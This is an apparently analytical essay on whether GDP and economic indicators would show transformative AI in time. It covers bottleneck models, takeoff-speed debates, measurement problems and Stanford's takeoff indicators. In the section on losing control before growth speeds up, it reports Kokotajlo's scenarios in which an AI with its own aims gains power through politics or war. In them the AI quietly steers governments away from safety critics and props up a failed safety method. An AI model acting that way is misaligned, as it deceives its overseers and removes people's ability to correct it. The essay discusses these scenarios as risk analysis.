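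For people's share of tasks to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% by 2030, firms would have to automate about 34% of the remaining tasks every year, about eight times the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for the computer industry. McCluskey expects such a jump mainly because AI recently became able to learn many kinds of tasks, whereas earlier machines each did one. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show this effect. McCluskey also cites the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, but these tasks are mostly cognitive, and he simply claims that the pattern will extend to physical work. That is the weakest step in his argument, since physical tasks like rewiring a building are exactly the kind that hold growth back in the slow simulation.

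McCluskey's argument about the period after 2030 is stronger. He expects weak links to remain, but to involve things like energy more than human labour. If machines do all the work, people can usually relieve an energy shortage by building more power plants, whereas they can't quickly train more skilled electricians. Growth would still depend on how fast the plants could be built.

Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), proposes changes to the model. He points out that little in it is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. AI might, for instance, help scientists combine earlier discoveries, which would raise φ. In the slow simulation, raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would push Φ just above 1, so growth would eventually explode. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the number of years until income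 becomes infinite, 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth). With φ at −1.8, that is more than two thousand years. With φ at −1 it is about 120 years, and with φ at zero about 27. For this change alone to matter soon, AI would have to make research very much easier.

Coey also suggests treating AI systems as a stock of digital workers that investment can expand. This would directly address the slow growth of human labour, but only in tasks digital workers can do. He adds that capital and labour may often do a task together. If an electrician with AI glasses can rewire twice as many buildings, productivity can rise quickly even in a task that needs a person. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them, and he doesn't estimate how much faster growth would be.

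### Could production do without the missing tasks?

Coey's most important objection is that people would direct innovation at whatever holds output back. In the model, each new idea helps across all tasks. In a real economy, if everything except electrical work became nearly free, electricians would earn enormous wages and firms would try hard to need fewer of them. Factories might build rooms with the wiring already inside, so that nobody had to rewire old ones. Output could then keep growing even if no robot could ever do an electrician's job.

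Jones and Tonetti allow for some of this. Their tasks are broad, such as tilling soil, and existed in 1950 or earlier, but the way people perform them can change. Farmers once tilled by hand, later used an ox and plough, and now use satellite-guided tractors. Jones and Tonetti count such reorganisation as better machines or faster automation. However, their simulations base the speed of this reorganisation on the past.

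The past record is a reasonable objection to expecting firms to suddenly get faster at redesigning work to need less labour. Wages have risen for 150 years, which has given firms a strong incentive to avoid using labour, yet people still do many tasks that nobody has found a way around. Customers also resist redesign when they care about the task itself, as parents care about who looks after their children. Reorganisation could be faster in future because AI could do much of the redesigning and the rewards would be far larger than before. If σ is one half and AI does everything else without limit, halving the human work needed per unit of output would double output. That is a strong incentive, but it doesn't establish how quickly anyone could respond.

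### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

In their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments to explosive growth. They consider what would happen if AI could broadly replace human labour, which is closer to full automation than the slow simulation gets this century. They tentatively judge most of these counterarguments unlikely to be decisive, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible with such AI but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

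**Regulation.** Governments could restrict the training of powerful models or forbid their use in particular jobs. The potential gains would give firms and competing countries a strong reason to resist, but Erdil and Besiroglu consider the intensity of regulation a key open question. Because of weak links, a law could limit growth without covering the whole economy. If rules reserved tasks worth 10% of income for people, unlimited AI in everything else would raise output only tenfold with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and only 2.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.3.

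**Physical inputs.** Factories and data centres need land, energy and minerals, which AI can't reproduce as easily as it can copy software. Erdil and Besiroglu also list physical bottlenecks among the open questions. An absolute limit on resources would prevent explosive growth only if it took effect early, since output would rise 1.3-fold in one year of 30% growth and 13.8-fold in ten. Construction times are a more immediate obstacle. An economy might have enough sunlight and ore for a hundred times its present output but still be unable to expand its mines and power lines by 30% a year.

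**Slow automation.** Explosive growth depends on how quickly AI automates tasks, as well as how many it eventually automates. A 13.8-fold rise in output means growth of 30% a year if it takes ten years, but only 5.4% a year if it takes fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu see a burst of rapid automation as one of three main ways to get explosive growth, along with the increasing returns described in the previous section and the speed at which people could expand an AI workforce. They leave the likely rate of automation open, which is where their uncertainty overlaps most with Jones and Tonetti's work.

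**Preference for humans.** People may want human priests, athletes or nurses even when machines would do the job better. This preference isn't among the review's key open questions, but it could limit growth if it persisted despite very large price differences. As other goods became abundant, people would spend a growing share of their income on human services, and growth would increasingly depend on how fast those services improved. The limit would be much weaker if most customers switched to machines once a human nurse cost twenty times as much.

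Erdil and Besiroglu also leave open how valuable superhuman abilities would be. In most arguments about weak links, AI does existing tasks more cheaply. AI that invented a new source of energy might remove several weak links at once, and a calculation based on today's income shares would not account for this.

### Clancy and Besiroglu's disagreement

Besiroglu had debated the question with the economist Matt Clancy earlier in 2023, in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20%, and Besiroglu at about 65%. Clancy gave more weight to the parts of innovation and production that AI might be slow to take over, while Besiroglu gave more weight to the increasing returns from an expandable AI workforce. The review with Erdil, published a few months later, put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at "about even". That was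 a joint estimate, so it doesn't show that Besiroglu had changed his mind.

A gap this large is unsurprising because so much depends on σ and the speed of automation. If σ is 0.3, AI that could do unlimited amounts of 93% of tasks by value would only triple output, but if σ is two thirds, it would multiply output by about 200. Economists haven't directly measured σ or the speed of automation for an economy with very capable AI. The economists in the 2026 survey leaned towards Clancy's view, with a median growth forecast of 3.5% a year even in the rapid scenario.

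### How bottlenecks change the inference

The stronger the bottlenecks, the less slow growth counts against capable AI. Suppose two people each see a 50% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work by 2100, and both think explosive growth is impossible without such AI. One expects strong bottlenecks and gives such AI a 15% chance of bringing explosive growth, while the other expects weak ones and gives it 65%. If the century ends without explosive growth, the first should lower the probability that the AI arrived from 50% to about 46%, and the second to about 26%.

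Slow growth is weaker evidence against capable AI if bottlenecks would limit growth anyway. If a shortage of electricians would keep growth at 3% whatever AI could do, we should expect 3% growth with or without capable AI. Bottlenecks aren't evidence against capable AI either, since they concern what happens after it arrives. A sceptic who believes in strong bottlenecks needs other reasons to doubt that AI will become capable, such as slow progress in robotics.

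Together, the two arguments count against TAI when it is defined by growth. Bottlenecks make it less likely that any AI will drive growth of 20 to 30% a year, and a century of 3% growth would show that none had. In Jones's slow simulation, for example, machines keep taking over human tasks throughout the century, but income per person never grows by more than about 3% a year, so nothing counts as transformative under the growth definition.

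## Whether GDP would show transformative AI in time

Even if AI eventually overcomes the bottlenecks and makes the world economy grow explosively, GDP figures could show this too late to be useful. Daniel Kokotajlo argues this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, his 2020 essay on Cotra's definition and similar uses of GDP. For people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI, he argues, the most important date is the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to change the outcome. It might be the day a company deploys a dangerous system, the day the system finishes training, or years earlier if weaker AI has already done lasting damage. Kokotajlo expects people to lose influence over a period rather than on a single day.

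Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI progress. One set of abilities would speed up the economy after some delay, and another set, after a different delay, would leave people unable to control the outcome. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect the two events to coincide unless someone can show that the abilities and the delays are similar. He compares predicting AI from growth trends to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperature trends. The comparison also shows the limits of his argument, because a long record without warming would still be some evidence of how much fuel people had burned.

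### Losing control before growth speeds up

Kokotajlo lists scenarios in which the point of no return comes before AI has much effect on GDP. In one, all the important abilities arrive nearly at once, and AI takes over before anyone has had time to put it to ordinary use. In another, AI gains power through politics or war, which might require fewer abilities than transforming an economy and might be affordable sooner. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace office workers, but it could be worth the price as a political faction's strategist. Conquest can also be faster than economic change. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, and it can take longer than that to design new products and build factories for them.

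An AI with its own aims might not need to seize power openly. If only a small group worries about it, persuading governments to keep ignoring that group could be enough. For example, if a company's safety method had failed without anyone noticing, the AI could support the respected people who already say the method works.

Other scenarios don't require an AI with aims of its own. A company or government that dismisses the risks could use AI tools to persuade others. Persuasive software could damage public debate so badly that people can't agree on safety measures. Rival superpowers could keep their best AI off the market. Somebody could use AI to cause a catastrophe, which may be easier than speeding up the world economy. Kokotajlo claims that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, but he doesn't name them. Research tools could also improve so fast that several more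 powerful generations exist before the first one affects GDP.

Kokotajlo concedes that the point of no return could also come when growth accelerates or years afterward. Having many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one happens before growth speeds up. But someone could write an equally long list of ways for AI to make money before it becomes dangerous. The scenarios are a good reason not to rely on growth as a warning, but they don't show that the warning would probably come too late.

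### The colonial precedent

European colonialism is Kokotajlo's main historical example. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He argues that by then people elsewhere could do little to stop European dominance. Yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth had already sped up by 1700, citing population figures. Population is a rough substitute for GDP in that period because it followed output.

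| Period | Population growth per year, United Kingdom | Population growth per year, world |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold.

Kokotajlo answered that an observer of world output would not have suspected a lasting change until about 1700, when it was already too late. However, he agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better sign than world output, and that the case supported him less than he had thought. The commenter suggested a modern equivalent in which American output doubles in 15 years (about 5% growth a year) and then again in seven (about 10%), and an observer accepts only at the end that growth has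 changed. Modern governments publish output figures every quarter, so economists would probably notice a change much sooner than anyone could have in 1700.

In a later review of his essay, Kokotajlo stood by it and added that most AI risk comes from scenarios in which the point of no return arrives before growth speeds up. He also reported that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano still wasn't convinced. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy one and speed up the economy before a substantially better version existed.

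### Christiano's case for an early warning

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to an overwhelming one, would be slow. By this he meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so on his view the economy would visibly accelerate before the most powerful AI arrived.

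Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a better one, so before anyone can build AI that makes output grow by 100% a year, someone should be able to build AI that makes it grow by, say, 50%. That AI would be very profitable, so investors would pay for it as soon as they could. He also expects deployment to speed up gradually. Today's AI spreads slowly and very powerful AI would spread fast, so AI in between should spread at an intermediate speed.

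A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows what the prediction involves. Suppose AI can do anything people do, total output is the sum of what people and AI produce, and AI's output triples every year. Ignoring ordinary growth, and setting people's output at 1, the totals are:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
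| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the four years before year 0, and adding ordinary growth of 3% a year brings it above double, which meets Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff. But three years before the final doubling begins, AI has added only about two percentage points to growth, which could be mistaken for a year of strong ordinary growth. Even a slow takeoff may therefore give only two or three years' warning.

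If AI's output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Over the previous four years, AI would have added only about 12% on top of ordinary growth. So the order of the doublings depends mainly on how fast AI's output grows. Christiano isn't certain of the order and gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the dispute.

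The warning could also come too late even if Christiano is right about growth. Kokotajlo imagines a government project that builds human-level AI costing $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output still doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, but the point of no return has already passed. Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by whether smaller failures come first, how aware people are of the risks, how many different AI systems and projects there are, and how strange the world has already become.

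### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated Christiano in 2021. Yudkowsky expected world GDP to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no period of 30% growth first.

Yudkowsky gave regulation as part of the explanation. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the time before it can be sold goes to trials and approval, so faster design would add little to output. A company close to building a dangerous AI might be able to use the same technology for a fully self-driving car, but in his example the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

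He also argued that gradual technical progress can have sudden effects. In a nuclear pile, neutrons die out if each one produces 0.999 others on average, and multiply without limit if each produces 1.001. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but very different effects on the world. Christiano answered that AI developers, unlike evolution, are selecting for economic usefulness, so they should find the useful intermediate versions. That is a good reason to expect some profitable AI first, but it doesn't guarantee that people will deploy it widely enough to double world output.

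Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would block better factories, solar panels, chips and power lines. Yudkowsky pointed out that the whole developed world rejects open borders, even though some economists estimate that they could double world output. His example shows that governments can refuse very large gains almost unanimously. But voters have reasons to oppose mass immigration that don't apply to cheaper solar panels, and one large country willing to build could visibly raise world growth.

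*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* similarly objects that governments might keep AI out of housing and medicine while companies build very strong AI tools. AI could then be useful for safety research long before it made everyone richer.

### What evidence would favour each side

Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that this would look like Christiano's prediction coming true if AI, rather than recovery from a pandemic, had clearly caused the growth. He had more trouble naming an observation that would support his own view in advance. AI that jumped from useless to very valuable in important industries would help his case, as would powerful AI that regulators kept out of most of the economy.

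AI companies' revenue could provide earlier evidence than GDP. In 2023, one supporter of slow takeoff took the fast view to mean that yearly revenue before takeoff might peak anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. On that reading, revenue above $100 billion would rule out four of the six steps and favour slow takeoff by a factor of three. A critic replied that believing in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how well ordinary AI will sell. Translation alone is worth about $60 billion a year, so nobody should have been surprised when AI earned its first billion. The critic is right about small amounts, but if AI revenue reached several trillion dollars, it would be hard to maintain that weaker AI matters little before the final breakthrough.

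Flat growth is ambiguous evidence for people who expect TAI very soon. Suppose two people each give TAI within three years a 50% chance. Both think that if TAI is that close and growth accelerates first, as Christiano expects, there is an 80% chance the acceleration would already be visible. One gives Christiano's order of events a 70% chance, and the other 30%. Neither sees any acceleration.

| Initial chance of Christiano's order | Chance of TAI within three years, after seeing flat growth | Chance of Christiano's order if TAI is that close |
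|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31% | 32% |
| 30% | 43% | 8% |

The first person loses much of their confidence that TAI is near, while the second mainly becomes more confident that it would arrive without warning. Kokotajlo reports a real disagreement of this kind, in which Christiano and Cotra mostly treated the lack of acceleration as evidence against TAI within ten years, while he mostly treated it as evidence against a slow takeoff.

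### Housing, health and other slow sectors

The economist Eli Dourado also expects regulation to keep growth low, though he was arguing against a near-term economic transformation rather than predicting a sudden takeover. He argues that the biggest obstacles in housing, energy, transport and health are mostly legal and political, and that computers, the internet and smartphones didn't remove them. He once expected the internet to end the power of American estate agents, but it didn't. In medicine, he cites a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, most of it due to how the industry works. Even if AI sped up drug discovery, new drugs would still have to go through those trials.

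Dourado expects AI to transform media, but he puts media at only about 2% of world output. He recalls trying online video in 1998, when it ran at about one frame a second, and deciding it would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he says he would have been right to predict that it would never contribute much to economic growth.

His argument is strongest for AI that improves existing services. Suppose the slow sectors make up half of all spending and grow by 1% a year. For total output to grow by 10% a year, the other sectors would have to grow by 19%. The slow sectors' share of spending would also rise as everything else became cheaper, as with the weak links in the previous section.

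According to one reply to Dourado, the semiconductor industry, though small today, could become the main source of faster growth by around 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, or by around 2030 if it doubled every year. It would need much more electricity, but solar power and batteries are improving, and countries that made it easy to build them could gain a large advantage. Dourado gives good reasons to expect a delay, but they weaken as AI becomes able to build things for itself and as countries lose more by keeping the old rules.

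### Adoption lags and the productivity J-curve

New technologies have also raised productivity slowly where the law wasn't the main obstacle. American cities had power stations in the 1880s, but electricity's largest effect on factory productivity came in the 1920s. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth didn't pick up until about 1995, and it slowed again after about ten years.

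Measured productivity may even fall at first, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a new technology, firms must train people, redesign their work and build up data and software. These are investments in intangible assets, which have no physical form but improve future production. National statistics count some of these investments but miss much of the spending on training and reorganisation. They count the workers who do the training and reorganising as inputs, but don't count the asset those workers create as output.

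If a firm whose 100 workers produce $10 million a year assigns ten of them to redesign the business around AI, its measured output falls to $9 million. When they finish, all 100 produce $12 million. Measured productivity first falls by 10% and then rises by 33%. The fall is misleading because the ten workers were producing a valuable asset that nobody counted, and the later rise is too large because part of it is the return on that asset.

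Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the unmeasured assets associated with American computer hardware and software would put the level of TFP about 16% higher by the end of 2017. If that gap had opened evenly over thirty years, it would be about half a percentage point a year. That could hide AI's first effects on growth, but not explosive growth. If true output grew by 30% a year and measured output by 3%, the unmeasured investment would have to equal 21% of everything produced after one year and 37% after two. Firms couldn't sustain that for long, and the completed investments would soon begin to raise measured output.

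AI might spread faster than electricity did because firms already have computers and internet connections, and AI could do some of the work of reorganising firms. Robots and new factories would take longer. A delay of five or ten years is plausible in either case, so today's growth is poor evidence about the AI of the next few years.

### What GDP leaves out

Statisticians can't simply add up tonnes of steel and hours of tuition, so they weight each good by its share of spending:

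growth of real output = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If people spend 5% of their money on a good, doubling its quantity adds about 5 percentage points to growth. If they spend 0.5% on it, the same doubling adds about half a point. An enormous technical advance can therefore have little effect on GDP if people spend little on the product. The effect also shrinks as the advance continues, because a good that becomes abundant usually becomes cheap, and its share of spending falls.

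John Wentworth argues that the smoothness of GDP growth is almost no evidence about whether AI progress will be smooth. Economists looking back after a huge jump in AI will calculate output at post-jump prices. Whatever AI made cheap will count for little at those prices, so things it didn't improve, such as paintings by old masters, will dominate the total.

The choice of prices can make a huge difference to measured growth. Suppose half of all spending goes on tasks that AI can do, and the quantity of these tasks rises tenfold while the quantity of everything else stays the same. If their price falls so far that their share of spending drops from 50% to 9%, as it would with an elasticity of one half, output grows by 450% at the old prices but only 9% at the new ones. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two indices, which gives growth of about 145%. Official figures published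 at the time would therefore show a huge boom, even if a later series at fixed new prices showed little growth.

Wentworth's argument works better for steady progress. If the quantity of the AI tasks doubles every year, they add 33% to output in the first year, then 20%, 11%, 6% and 3% in the next four, even though the technology improves at the same rate throughout. The argument also works well for goods that start with a tiny share of spending, as computers did, but less well for AI that suddenly takes over work on which people already spend half their money.

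Wentworth prefers to use old prices when asking how strange the future would look to people today. In a hypothetical from one reply, somebody finds a way to make caviar very cheaply and then invents a car that runs on it. Output measured at today's caviar prices would soar, but the world would look much as it does now.

### New products and full automation

Philip Trammell thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of prices. His 2025 paper, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that new products can overturn the standard result, found in Trammell and Korinek, that full automation greatly raises growth.

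In a later essay, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the quantity of performances grows by 1% a year. People are better off because they have as much food as before and can also listen to music. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on quartets, so measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

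If the quartets later disappeared, people would have the same food as if quartets had never been invented, but measured GDP would be lower, because growth slowed while people listened to them and output fell when they stopped. GDP can therefore depend on the order of past events as well as on what people have now. Trammell shows that this can't happen if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending between goods in the same proportions at every income. In reality, the rich spend a smaller share of their income on basic food than the poor do, so these conditions don't hold.

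Full automation could have a similar effect if AI also invented many new products. Suppose old goods have fallen to 10% of spending and their output grows by 30% a year, while the output of new goods grows by 2%. Total growth would be 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2, or 4.8%. This could happen even if machines produced everything, as long as people spent most of their money on products whose output grew slowly. The usual argument about weak links, by contrast, requires some tasks that only people can do.

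Trammell points out that output of new products might grow slowly because having more products may mean fewer researchers working on each one, and because manufacturers may need practice before they can produce a new good in quantity. In his example, anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

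His result shows that even full automation doesn't logically guarantee explosive GDP growth. *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation*, the summary of this work, says only that the standard result "can fail". For it to fail, new products would have to attract most spending quickly while their output grew slowly, even though the same machines could presumably expand their production too. GDP also counts investment, so building robots and power plants at great speed would add to growth even if consumers had moved on to something else. Slow measured growth after full automation is therefore possible, but only if several things happen together.

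The usual evidence that GDP correlates with prosperity also doesn't show whether the faster-growing of two possible futures would be better or more technologically advanced. Trammell accepts that richer countries are generally better places to live, and that people are generally better off in decades when GDP is higher. Both would also be true in his quartet economy.

### Free products

GDP also leaves out most of the benefit of free products. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid teacher, students may learn more while measured spending falls. Trammell describes the GDP-B project ("B" for "benefits"), in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask people in surveys how much money they would accept to give up a product. If someone would need $500 to go without a free service for a year, GDP-B includes that benefit even though nobody paid for it. Trammell thinks such surveys could fix the problem of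 new and free goods if everybody had the same tastes and spending patterns. They wouldn't fix the problem in his quartet example.

Free products would have to be extraordinarily valuable to hide explosive growth from GDP. In an economy of $30 trillion and 340 million people, hiding 20 percentage points of growth for one year would take $6 trillion of extra benefits, or about $18,000 a person, and the benefits would have to grow by even more the next year. A free AI doctor might be worth that much to someone who was seriously ill, but hardly to everyone every year. Free products could easily hide an extra point or two of growth, though, which matters when economists are looking for the first effects of AI.

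### Decades of slow growth

Slow growth is stronger evidence against TAI the longer it lasts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that TAI will have arrived by a certain date, and that explosive growth is impossible without it. Five years after that date, there might still be an 80% chance of ordinary growth even if TAI had arrived, because of delays in its effects. Seeing ordinary growth would then lower the 50% only to 44%. After thirty years, the chance of ordinary growth with TAI might be 20%, because of regulation and other bottlenecks, and seeing it would lower the 50% to 17%. Allowing for mismeasurement might raise the 20% to 35%, in which case the 50% would fall to 26%. These inputs are guesses, but thirty years of slow growth would be uninformative only if mismeasurement were very likely.

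Other records could help separate slow progress from bad measurement. New art forms and free software might distort GDP, but machines would still use electricity and builders would still put up factories. If in 2060 electricity use and construction had grown no faster than they do now, and the same diseases still killed people at the same ages, then progress had probably been slow, not just badly measured.

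## What economic data and bond markets show so far

An approaching change in growth could show up in other economic data as well as in electricity use and construction. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus searched American data on productivity, income and investment for signs of such a change. He defined a singularity as a boundary after which improvements in information technology and AI spread through the economy and growth rises sharply. A journal published the paper in 2021, so his conclusions predate ChatGPT.

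### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus built a growth model in which the main question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, growth accelerates, and if not, the other inputs act as weak links. The model implies that several statistics should start to move before growth explodes. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six of them, three of which the lab now follows itself:

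| Statistic | What should happen if explosive growth is near | Does Stanford follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | Elasticity of substitution above 1 | No, because current and consistent estimates are hard to get |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Yes |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Yes |
| Capital relative to output | Rises, and at an increasing rate | No, because the direction is unclear |
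| Information technology's share of capital | Rises | Yes |
| Productivity growth missing from national accounts | Rises | No, because it is hard to measure |

The fourth row shows how much a test can depend on its model. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, which would raise the ratio of capital to output. In the economy described earlier, where machines do all the work, output equals c × A × K, so the ratio is 1/(c × A) and falls as technology improves. If capital is worth three years of output, a doubling of technology reduces that to a year and a half. Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks the ratio might rise at first, while firms accumulate machines that can't yet replace many people, and fall later. Since either a rise or a fall could be a sign of takeoff, the ratio is nearly useless as a warning.

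Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". Davidson counted seven tests in Nordhaus's paper, of which five went against an approaching singularity and two pointed to one around 2100. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a link post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists only six tests but also concludes that a singularity before 2100 is unlikely. The test that failed most clearly was productivity growth, which was slowing down when it should have been speeding up.

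A test can indicate that a singularity is coming but is still far off. Suppose capital's share of income is 35% and rises by half a percentage point a year. The share is moving in the direction expected before a singularity, but it would take ninety years to reach 80%. That estimate assumes the share keeps rising at the same rate. If AI suddenly became able to do many more jobs, the share could rise much faster, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier data. The tests are decent evidence that no takeoff had begun when Nordhaus ran them, but much weaker evidence about the middle of the century.

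### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford lab's Takeoff Tracker repeats the exercise every month with twelve American indicators. By "takeoff" the lab means explosive growth driven by AI, in which capital replaces labour so well that accumulating capital is enough to keep growth going. These were the readings in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note from June with data up to May:

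| Evidence for takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computing and communications equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity; the ten-year real interest rate; growth in energy consumption; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital |

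The lab put none of the twelve in its fourth class, "contradictory", and found no decisive evidence of takeoff. Philip Trammell, who works on the project, writes that there is "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in macroeconomic data.

The two measures in the last row come closest to testing the theory. They show how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, and how much to workers, across its whole supply chain. Suppose a server costs $1,000. Its maker spends $600 on parts and keeps $400, half of which goes to capital. If 70% of the $600 eventually goes to capital too, capital's share of the server is 62%. At 100%, machines would be making machines without human labour, which is the feedback loop that produces explosive growth in the models. For electronics, capital's share is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is also flat,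 and is below a peak from earlier this century.

### How the lab classes a reading

An indicator can rise for many reasons, so the lab compares each one with what chance alone might have produced:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data from (usually) 1997 to 2019, with an allowance for the way good and bad years cluster together. It first converts shares to a scale without upper or lower limits.
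2. It simulates many possible histories after 2019. In these, the trend stops in 2010, and the indicator fluctuates around its fitted level for that year.
3. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated ones. A reading at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence and one between the 80th and 95th is mild. A reading at or below the 20th is contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

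Stopping the trend in 2010 has a large effect on the results. An indicator that rose steadily from 1997 to 2019, and has kept rising at the same pace, will now be far above its 2010 level and can count as strong evidence without having accelerated. The lab does this on purpose because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself. But both of the strong readings come from trends of this kind. The lab notes that each indicator continues "its historical upward trend", and language models did not start either trend.

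Some indicators would also look like takeoff by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, each would have a 20% chance of landing in the mild or strong range, so we'd expect about 2.4 of the twelve to do so, but five did. If the indicators were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 7%. But three of the five overlap because they all track the growing share of computers and software in what businesses own, so the true probability is higher. The mild reading for computing equipment is also less striking than it sounds, because its share has only returned to the level of the early 2000s, when no takeoff followed.

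### Why a rising capital share proves little

Capital's share of income would have to approach 100% if machines did all the work. But it can also rise because employers gain bargaining power over workers, companies face less competition, or firms move labour-intensive work abroad. Ordinary automation, of the kind seen since 1950, can raise it too.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeoff is approaching. They think the capital share would almost certainly be rising if one were (95%), but would probably be rising even if not (80%). Seeing it rise should increase their estimate to about 12%. They would need to see the pace of the rise change to update much further.

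A flat capital share wouldn't be very reassuring either, because AI could do a great deal of work so cheaply that its owners earned only a small share of income from it, as with computers since 2000. The capital share is most useful alongside productivity growth. If both rose quickly at the same time, it would be hard to explain why without large-scale automation. So far, productivity growth hasn't changed.

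### Young workers

The same research note reports one sign of AI that isn't visible in the totals. The lab used payroll records from 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers in matched occupations when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It ranked the occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Employment of workers of all ages has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed, a much smaller gap.

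Economists disagree about the cause. A Danish study found a similar age pattern, but the pattern was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Another study attributed the decline in junior hiring to remote work, and the Budget Lab at Yale found little relation between exposure to AI and total employment. Even if AI is entirely responsible, the effect on the economy is small and may not show in output. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, so even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 3.8% fall in their employment would have removed less than 0.3% of all jobs in a year.

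### Building data centres and using AI

Recent American growth, about 2.4% a year for output and 1% for TFP, is ordinary, and the lab's neutral readings are consistent with this. But AI can affect output in two ways, and the overall growth rate doesn't show how much each contributes.

Building data centres raises GDP immediately, even if nobody ever uses them, because national accounts count it as investment. If American firms spend $200 billion more on data centres than they did the year before, in a $30 trillion economy, that adds about 0.67 percentage points to growth. But if $120 billion of the increase goes on imported chips and servers, national accounts subtract that amount because the goods were produced abroad, and the contribution falls to about 0.27 points. Estimates of how much AI investment adds to growth can therefore differ by a factor of two or more because some ignore imports.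 Estimates should also allow for the work that the builders and electricians would otherwise have done.

Data-centre spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If firms spend the same amount the following year, it adds nothing to growth, and if they cut back, it reduces growth. For data-centre spending alone to add 20 percentage points to American growth, it would have to rise by $6 trillion in a single year, with the whole increase spent on domestic production.

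Using AI affects the economy differently from building it. When AI lets an accountant finish in an hour what used to take two, the economy can produce more with the same people, and the gain remains after construction stops. The theory of explosive growth depends on such gains, which should appear in productivity statistics, subject to the delays and omissions described in the previous section. CBO allows for 0.1 percentage points a year from them. Fast economic growth with flat productivity would suggest a construction boom. If productivity rose while output held steady, AI might be doing more of the work while people worked less.

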